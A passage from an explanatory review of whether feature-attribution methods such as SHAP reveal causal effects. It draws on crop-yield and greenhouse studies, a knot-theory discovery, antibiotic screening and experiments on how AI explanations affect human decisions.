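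The size of that score also depends on which seasons the researchers explained. They used the first 18 seasons as comparison data and scored the last two, which were about ten years later than the average comparison season. If the network had learned a steady upward trend, a season from the middle of the period would have had a crop-year score near zero. The paper warns against reading the SHAP results as causal.

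The soybean study tests its predictions more convincingly than the capsicum study. The researchers left out each of 20 seasons in turn, predicted its yield, and compared the errors with those from using the average of the previous five years as the prediction. The typical error was 149 kilograms per hectare for the best network and 285 for the five-year average. This is strong evidence that the inputs help predict yield in a season the network hasn't seen, but not that changing any one of them would change yield.

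### What can agreement with agronomists confirm?

Before running the networks for *Interpretability of deep learning models for crop yield forecasting* (2023), Paudel, de Wit and colleagues asked five experts which inputs should raise or lower yields. The experts knew the data and included two of the paper's authors. Four of the five later judged Gradient SHAP scores for wheat and maize in France.

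The experts expected irrigated area to raise wheat yields, but the network gave it a negative effect. After discussion, they attributed this to irrigation being concentrated in the south, where wheat yields are low. This explanation is sensible, and it means the score doesn't show how irrigation affects wheat. They gave a similar explanation for the negative effect of elevation, which is that higher land tends to have soil that holds less water.

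The discussion also shows that this kind of check doesn't really test the network if experts can explain a positive score and a negative one equally well. Agreement about the biomass inputs is also weak evidence because several of them were outputs of an established crop model, which already calculates growth from the weather. We should therefore expect higher simulated growth to predict higher yields.

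The check was more useful when the scores were clearly wrong. The experts expected very high temperatures around flowering to reduce yields, but high temperatures then raised the network's wheat predictions. Paudel and colleagues attribute this to extreme temperatures being rare in the data. For maize, the experts couldn't make sense of several scores, including a negative one for irrigated maize area. The maize networks were also not significantly better than a straight line through the previous five years' yields, so there was little reason to trust their scores.

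Disagreement between experts and an attribution score can be more informative than agreement. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a score has the sign experts expect 95% of the time if it reflects a real effect on the crop, and 60% of the time if it doesn't. An analyst who starts with even odds should raise the probability of a real effect to 61% if the experts agree with the score and lower it to 11% if they disagree. These figures assume that the experts commit to a sign before they see the score.

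Agreement with existing knowledge also can't confirm a new finding, because there is nothing to compare it with. A news summary, Science Societies' *Explainable AI helps describe how weather conditions impact sunflower yield* (2025), describes models trained on half a century of American county records. Their results for summer heat and drought match existing knowledge, but they also link lower yields to warmer, drier winters, which fall outside the growing season. Dry winters might leave less water in the soil, or warm ones might help pests survive. Both hypotheses are worth testing, but the match on summer drought doesn't show that the winter effect is causal.

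Greenhouse controllers apply agronomic knowledge, for instance by heating when the crop needs it, and this can make the scores look wrong. In the invented records, it made heating seem harmful.

### Causal Shapley values

One way to make attribution more causal is to draw a graph of which inputs affect which others. Ordinary conditional Shapley values ask what the other inputs tend to be when an input has a given value. Causal Shapley values ask what would happen to the other inputs if someone set it to that value. For a set K of inputs,

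v(K) = average of f(X) after setting X_K = x_K

where the inputs outside K respond as the graph indicates.

In the heating example, the correct graph has an arrow from sunlight to heating, because the controller responds to the sun. If someone turns up the heating, the sun doesn't become weaker. Suppose the network has learned the true formula, 50 + 6S + Q, and the baseline is the average of the records. For the dullest day, the different versions divide the total of −5 as follows:

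| Version | Sunlight | Heating |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −6.0 | +1.0 |
| Conditional | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Causal, with sunlight affecting heating | −5.5 | +0.5 |
| Causal, with the arrow reversed | −3.0 | −2.0 |

With the correct arrow, heating gets a positive score, but only half the true effect of 1, because causal Shapley values average over both orders. Heating adds 1 when it comes first and nothing when sunlight comes first, because sunlight's effect then already includes the controller's response. In this case, the marginal score would better serve a grower who wants to know the effect of heating on a day with fixed sunlight.

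The result depends on the graph, and the scores alone can't show whether an arrow is reversed. The graph changes only how the method divides the prediction, so the result also depends on what the network learned. If the network had learned 50 − 5Q, sunlight and heating would each score −2.5 even with the correct graph, and heating would still seem harmful.

In a greenhouse, unlike most systems for which people draw causal graphs, the analyst can look up many of the arrows instead of guessing them, because the control software contains the rules for heating, venting and dosing. This helps only if the records include everything the controller responds to and every change the grower makes by hand. Bashir and colleagues' network, which predicts settings from sensor readings, might help to reconstruct a lost control rule, but not to estimate how those settings affect yield.

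### Changing one setting in a simulator

A process-based simulator, like the one Hemming and colleagues used, calculates the greenhouse climate and crop growth from equations. An analyst can run it twice with identical weather, change only the heating, and compare the yields. Sunlight can't confound the comparison because it is the same in both runs.

The comparison gives the effect of heating on the simulated crop. Applying it to real plants assumes that the equations include the important processes and that their parameters suit the cultivar and greenhouse. If the equations leave out disease, for example, a humid greenhouse may look better in the simulator than it would be in practice. Bie and colleagues corrected large CO2 errors in their simulator, which is a reason to check it against local records before applying its results to real plants.

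Simulators can also test the attribution method. The analyst would run the simulator under the greenhouse's usual control rule, train a network on the resulting records, and score its inputs. Changing each setting in the simulator would then show whether the scores had the right sign and size. In the heating example, the network's score per unit of heating would be −5 and the simulated effect +1, so the method would fail. Such a failure is a strong reason to distrust the method's scores on real records collected under the same control rule. Success is weaker evidence that the scores are right, because the real greenhouse may have confounders that the simulator lacks.

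### Randomised setpoint trials

The most direct evidence comes from changing a setting, such as the heating setpoint, at random and weighing the harvest. Random assignment prevents the weather, the controller and the grower's judgement from determining which crops get more heat. The difference in average yield then estimates the effect of the setpoint, including any effects through venting or humidity that would also occur in normal use.

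The trial needs enough independent crops. Suppose whole-season yields in comparable compartments have a standard deviation of 2 units, and heating at 1 instead of −1 adds 2 units. A trial would need about 16 compartments at each setting for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the grower allows only half that change in heating, the difference is 1 unit and each setting needs about 63. Weighing every plant or recording the climate every five minutes doesn't reduce these numbers much, because plants in one compartment share the same heating and many of the same accidents.

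Switching the same compartments between settings would require fewer compartments, but it assumes that the effect of one setting has worn off before measurements for the next begin. Capsicum fruit take several weeks to ripen, so switching every few days would mix the effects of different settings in the same harvest.

Varying several settings in one trial also saves space. If light, CO2 and temperature each have two levels, a trial of all eight combinations uses every compartment in all three comparisons and also shows whether light and CO2 work better together. If the effect of temperature has a peak, the trial needs at least three temperature levels. In the five-input model, −0.2 and 1 are equally far from the best temperature, so a trial with only these two levels would find no effect.

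The results apply to the range of values and the conditions tested in the trial. A winter trial of lamp light may poorly predict how the crop responds in summer, and results from one cultivar may not apply to another.

Growers who can't set aside compartments could add small random offsets to the heating their controller chooses. The new records would contain the independent variation the old ones lacked, and a network retrained on sunlight and heating could learn the correct effect. With offsets of 0.5 on the invented scale, 100 harvests would give a standard error of 0.4, provided each harvest reflected only its own period's heating. Offsets of 0.1 would disturb the crop less, but the same precision would take 2,500 harvests, or about 25 years of picking twice a week.

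## Do these explanations help people to decide or discover?

Attribution scores can suggest what to investigate, but they can't establish what makes a crop grow. A suggestion is more useful when it is easy to check. In mathematics, a proof can show whether it is correct, and one of the best-known successes of attribution is a theorem about knots.

### From gradient scores to a theorem

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots by their invariants, quantities that stay the same when the loop bends or stretches. Some are algebraic, and others come from the geometry of the space around the knot. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected an undiscovered link between the two kinds. They trained a network to predict the signature, an algebraic invariant that is always a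 whole number, from about a dozen geometric ones.

On knots left out of training, the network predicted the signature correctly 78% of the time and was never off by more than 2. The baseline accuracy was 25%, so there was probably a relationship to find. The researchers then scored each input by

rᵢ = average over all knots of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

where L is the network's error on one knot, as measured in training. This resembles averaging the absolute slopes in Morris screening, except that the slopes are those of the error instead of the prediction.

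Three inputs stood out, all describing the surface of a thin tube around the knot. One is the longitudinal translation λ, which concerns the direction along the tube. The other two are the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation μ = a + bi, which concerns the direction around it. A new network given only these three inputs was about as accurate as the original. This is better evidence than the scores because it directly tests whether the other inputs are needed.

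The scores didn't show how the three quantities combine. The mathematicians worked that out by defining a new one, the natural slope:

slope = real part of λ/μ = λa / (a² + b²)

With invented values of λ = 20, a = 1 and b = 2, the slope is 4. The signature was roughly half the slope, so here it would be about 2. A linear model that used only the slope also reached 78% accuracy.

Davies and colleagues conjectured that twice the signature never differs from the slope by more than a constant multiple of the knot's volume plus another constant. Several large datasets supported this, but it was false. The team built about 36,000 knots from special braids in order to find counterexamples, and some of them broke the rule. The researchers then proved a revised version:

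|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

Here c is a constant, and the injectivity radius is another geometric invariant that had scored fairly high. It is small when the space around the knot contains a very short loop. The radius is rarely very small in practice, which probably explains why ordinary datasets had supported the first conjecture.

The scores narrowed a dozen candidates to three, so the mathematicians knew where to look. Their proof covers every hyperbolic knot (the large class for which these geometric invariants exist), including knots unlike any in the data, and it does not depend on whether gradient scores are reliable.

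### Would older statistics have worked as well?

In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), the computer scientist Ernest Davis argues that the knot result owes little to deep learning. He divides the work into 11 steps and finds machine learning in only two: measuring the network's accuracy and picking out the three inputs. The problem had 12 inputs, a simple approximate formula and nearly three million examples, so he thinks conventional statistics would probably have been enough. He also objects to the claim that the network guided the mathematicians' intuition. In his view, they learned from it which inputs seemed important, and any intuitive understanding came from their own work.

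Davis didn't try the conventional analysis, and its simplest version might have failed. With λ = 20 and b = 2, raising a from 1 to 2 increases the slope from 4 to 5, but raising it to 4 brings the slope back to 4. A linear regression on the original inputs could therefore easily underrate a. Permutation importance with a model built from decision trees would have captured the curve, so Davis may well be right that nobody needed a neural network. Davies and colleagues describe their gradient scores as broadly similar to classical sensitivity analysis. But Davis's objection applies more to the network than to attribution, because the mathematicians would have needed some way to rank the inputs whichever model they used.

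Davis accepts that deep learning did more in the paper's other result, which concerns the mathematics of symmetry. The network predicted a short polynomial from a graph with as many as 362,880 nodes. Gradient scores picked out parts of the graph in which one type of edge was unusually common, even though the network never received the labels that distinguish the types. This unexpected pattern led the mathematicians to a way of splitting the graph in two, and they proved that one such split always gives the polynomial.

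They also conjectured that every split of this kind works, and confirmed it in about three million cases but did not prove it. The first knot conjecture also fit large datasets before counterexamples were found, so this check is encouraging but not conclusive.

*Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) makes a fairly modest case for deep learning, recommending it for spotting patterns, deciding where counterexamples might lie and choosing which part of a calculation to do next. Davis could probably agree with much of that, apart from the word "intuition".

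### Antibiotics with a shared structure

Laboratory tests can take the place of the proof. In 2023, Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues published a search for antibiotics. They first measured how well each of 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and whether it harmed human cells. They trained networks on the results, then used the networks to score about 12 million other compounds.

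A search algorithm examined the compounds with the highest predicted activity, looking in each for a small part of the molecule that was enough to produce a high prediction. If many promising compounds contained the same part, they might belong to a new class of antibiotics. Chemists can test this hypothesis by obtaining compounds with that structure.

The team tested 283 compounds, and the active ones were concentrated in the classes the algorithm had suggested. This concentration is evidence that the attribution was useful. Two compounds from one class stood out, and this class reduced infections with drug-resistant *S. aureus* in mice. The mouse results don't add to the evidence for attribution, because they would be just as good if the compounds had been found by luck.

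The attribution identified a structure, but researchers needed further experiments to find out how it kills bacteria. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong says there is "pretty strong evidence" that the compounds disrupt the electrochemical gradient across bacterial membranes, which bacteria use for energy. A nonprofit planned to study the compounds' possible clinical use, so they were not yet medicines.

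In both discoveries, the researchers could easily get new cases to check. The mathematicians could generate thousands of knots, and the chemists could test hundreds of compounds in dishes. But a grower with a hypothesis about lamp light may have to wait a season for one result.

### Prediction alone or prediction with an explanation?

A grower usually has to accept or reject a recommendation without first proving it correct or testing it in a trial. To find out whether explanations help, researchers must compare people who see a prediction and an explanation with people who see only the prediction. Comparing them with people who see neither would mix the effect of the explanation with that of the prediction. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates these effects by revealing the prediction and the explanation in stages within the same decision.

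*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 320 people recruited online. Each person judged 20 cases, deciding either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right in about 67% to 76% of cases. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction, while the rest also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

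The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but people who saw them followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive texts may also have slowed people down and made it harder for them to tell good predictions from bad ones. These explanations were written arguments, not attribution scores, but Marusich and colleagues add that studies of explanations based on feature importance typically find no improvement in decisions either.

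A short calculation shows how reliance can rise while accuracy hardly changes. Suppose a share p of the predictions is right, and people follow a share r of the right ones and a share w of the wrong ones. When there are only two possible answers,

accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

The table uses invented figures for an AI that is right 70% of the time.

| Effect of the explanation | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed | Accuracy |
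|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85% | 60% | 71.5% |
| Raises reliance equally | 90% | 65% | 73.5% |
| Raises reliance more when the AI is wrong | 90% | 72% | 71.4% |
| Helps people spot errors | 90% | 50% | 78.0% |

In the second row, accuracy improves only because the AI is right more often than not, and people are no better at catching its mistakes. A gain of two points would also be easy to miss in this experiment, which had 80 people per type of explanation. So the result is good evidence against a large benefit but can't rule out a small one.

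More reliance on an AI can be good when the AI is more accurate than the person using it. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) describes a study in which people could accept an AI's estimate of a house price or make their own. Their errors tended to be larger when they made their own. This doesn't prove that they should always have followed the AI, because they may have chosen to make their own estimates when the houses were hard to value.

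Experts may make better decisions without an explanation. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), clinicians judging skin conditions did best when they saw only the model's prediction. Text written by a language model raised confidence even when the model was wrong, and people often found vague reasons more convincing than specific ones. DHInsights reports that the study involved primary care physicians and people without medical training, and that some participants saw images of similar skin conditions instead of text. People relied more on the AI when they saw the explanation before forming their own view. A greenhouse interface could apply this by asking growers what they would do before showing them the recommendation.

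Explanations sometimes help people decide. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments in which people judged texts with the help of an AI. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved decisions when the task was to detect deceptive writing. They added little when the task was to decide whether a text was positive or negative, because they contained almost nothing that people didn't already know. Most readers can see which words make a review negative, but they may not know which words are typical of fake reviews.

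The same distinction probably matters in a greenhouse. A grower who can see that the day is dull learns little from a high score for low sunlight, but might not have known about a forecast of a cold morning, as in Naagarajan and colleagues' heating example.

The wider literature is mixed on whether explanations based on input scores are safer than those based on similar examples. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an income-prediction study in which explanations based on input scores tended to increase reliance on a mistaken AI. In a study of stock trading, people relied more on a confident but mistaken AI when the explanations consisted of similar examples.

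### Fraud analysts and data scientists

Many of these experiments use volunteers with no special knowledge of the task. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) instead tested three professional fraud analysts, using real card transactions and the model from their own fraud-prevention system. The analysts saw the transaction data alone, the data with the model's risk score, or the data and score with an explanation from one of three methods, including SHAP and LIME.

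Participants were most accurate, and slowest, when they had only the data. They were more accurate with explanations than with only the risk score, but less accurate than without the model. An evaluation that left out the data-only condition would have made the explanations look successful.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) repeated the test with the same analysts under conditions closer to their normal work, where they can escalate a doubtful transaction. Escalating takes more time and money but is much more likely to lead to the right decision. The new study found no evidence that the explanations added anything useful. With only three analysts, both results are weak evidence about fraud analysts in general. But the changed conclusion is a good reason to test greenhouse explanations under realistic stakes, where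 a wrong decision might waste a night's heating or damage a crop.

Technical training doesn't necessarily stop people from trusting explanations too much. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools, including SHAP, and conducted a survey of 197 data scientists. They found that data scientists often overtrusted and misused the tools, and that few could accurately describe what the plots showed. A supplier therefore can't assume its own analysts will catch a misleading ranking before it reaches the grower.

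### Liking, understanding and better decisions

Studies often measure whether people like an explanation, which is much easier than measuring whether it helps them. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a report based on SHAP scores increased their trust in a model that classifies heartbeats, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The paper acknowledges that the survey is not clinical validation. Greater trust in a model will improve a doctor's decisions only if its predictions are reliable enough to justify that trust.

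Acceptance has the same limitation. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products before and after seeing a system's advice. They accepted the advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with SHAP scores or no explanation. This is useful for designing an interface, since a grower might also prefer "the crop will be too cold by dawn" to a bar chart. But a clear explanation would also make people more likely to accept bad advice.

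People may value explanations before seeing any. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, nurses and physicians rated explanations as important at the start, and their ratings didn't change significantly after they saw several kinds. Interviews can reveal more about what an explanation is for. Cardiovascular professionals in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* generally liked SHAP for a quick overview, but when a case was uncertain, they wanted to see how changing the inputs would alter the prediction. A response curve would meet the same need for a grower.

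Measuring understanding requires a different test. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) warns that people often think they understand a model better than they do, so asking them whether they understand it isn't enough. A researcher can instead ask them to predict what the model will do with a new input. In the earlier example of the warm greenhouse, a grower who had seen only temperature's high score would probably fail this test.

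Better understanding may not change decisions. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues, who used a language model to turn SHAP scores into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the scores alone in 93% of cases, and they understood the model's reasoning much better when tested. Yet the stories didn't affect how often people agreed with the model, and the other two results aren't evidence that anyone made better decisions.

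### Rewriting SHAP scores as advice for rice farmers

Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues tested whether a language model could turn SHAP results into useful farming advice (*Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, 2025). They trained a model built from decision trees on 66 yearly records from 28 rice fields, all on one farm in Fukushima, Japan. Its 37 inputs described the soil, the weather and how the farmer managed each field.

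In round 0, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 received a plot of the SHAP scores and wrote recommendations for farmers. In each of ten more rounds, it wrote code for additional analyses, received the results and rewrote its advice. Twelve crop scientists then scored all 11 versions from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, such as clarity and practicality. They saw the versions in random order and didn't know which round each came from. Fourteen language models also scored the versions.

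| Judges | Round 0 | Highest average | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (round 3) | 2.64 |
| Language models | 4.78 | 6.21 (round 4) | 5.18 |

The early improvement came largely from more specific advice. In round 0, the advice was to use shallow flooding during hot periods. In round 3, it was to keep the water 3 to 5 centimetres deep in cool periods, and to check that the daily maximum temperature stayed above 25 °C for the first 40 days after transplanting. Later versions were longer and more abstract, and by round 10 the language model had produced 93 figures.

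More specific advice isn't necessarily more accurate. The records cover only three seasons on one farm, so they provide little independent evidence about the weather. The 25 °C threshold could partly reflect differences between rice varieties or planting dates. The yield model reproduced 75% of the variation when the researchers left out one record at a time, but the remaining records included other fields from the same season. This check doesn't test how well the model would predict a new season, let alone whether following its thresholds would raise the yield.

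The scores for considering costs show a weakness in expert ratings. They rose until rounds 7 and 8, although the data contained no costs or prices. The language model had added unsupported economic reasoning, and the crop scientists gave it credit for covering the subject. Yamaguchi and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend stopping after three or four rounds. That recommendation is based on a single series of rewrites, so another run might peak earlier or later.

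The language models scored every criterion higher than the crop scientists did but ranked the rounds in a similar order. Individual models differed greatly in how closely they matched the experts. Gemini 3.0 Pro, the best judge, placed the peak within one round of the experts' peak on seven of eight measures (the seven criteria and their average). Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the advice, did so on only one. A supplier that uses a language model to write explanations should therefore not rely on the same model to check them.

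The study is good evidence that crop scientists preferred some versions of the advice to others, but no farmers judged it. Nobody grew rice with the advice, so the study can't show which version would have produced the best harvest.

### What growers did with the greenhouse interface

*How we made greenhouse controllers explain themselves* is a developer's account of an interface that answers questions about a greenhouse controller's decisions. The developer writes that the team watched growers use the interface, trust it, argue with it and occasionally win the argument.

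This is weak evidence, because the post doesn't give the number of growers, describe what they had to do, or compare them with growers who saw only the controller's settings. Growers may also be polite when the developers are sitting next to them. Naagarajan and Streif's published evaluation doesn't fill this gap, because it assessed the texts, not the growers' decisions.

The arguments that growers won are the most promising evidence that explanations help people decide. If a grower read the explanation, noticed that the controller had made a mistake and corrected it, the explanation improved a decision. But a confident grower could also have won an argument when the controller was right. The developers could check whether explanations improve decisions by recording each time a grower overrides a recommendation and comparing the results with those of growers who see no explanations.

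Such a test would need many decisions. If the controller is wrong in one recommendation out of 20, a grower who reviews 200 recommendations will see only about ten mistakes. Researchers could add deliberate errors to get more evidence, preferably in a simulator where the errors can't harm a crop.
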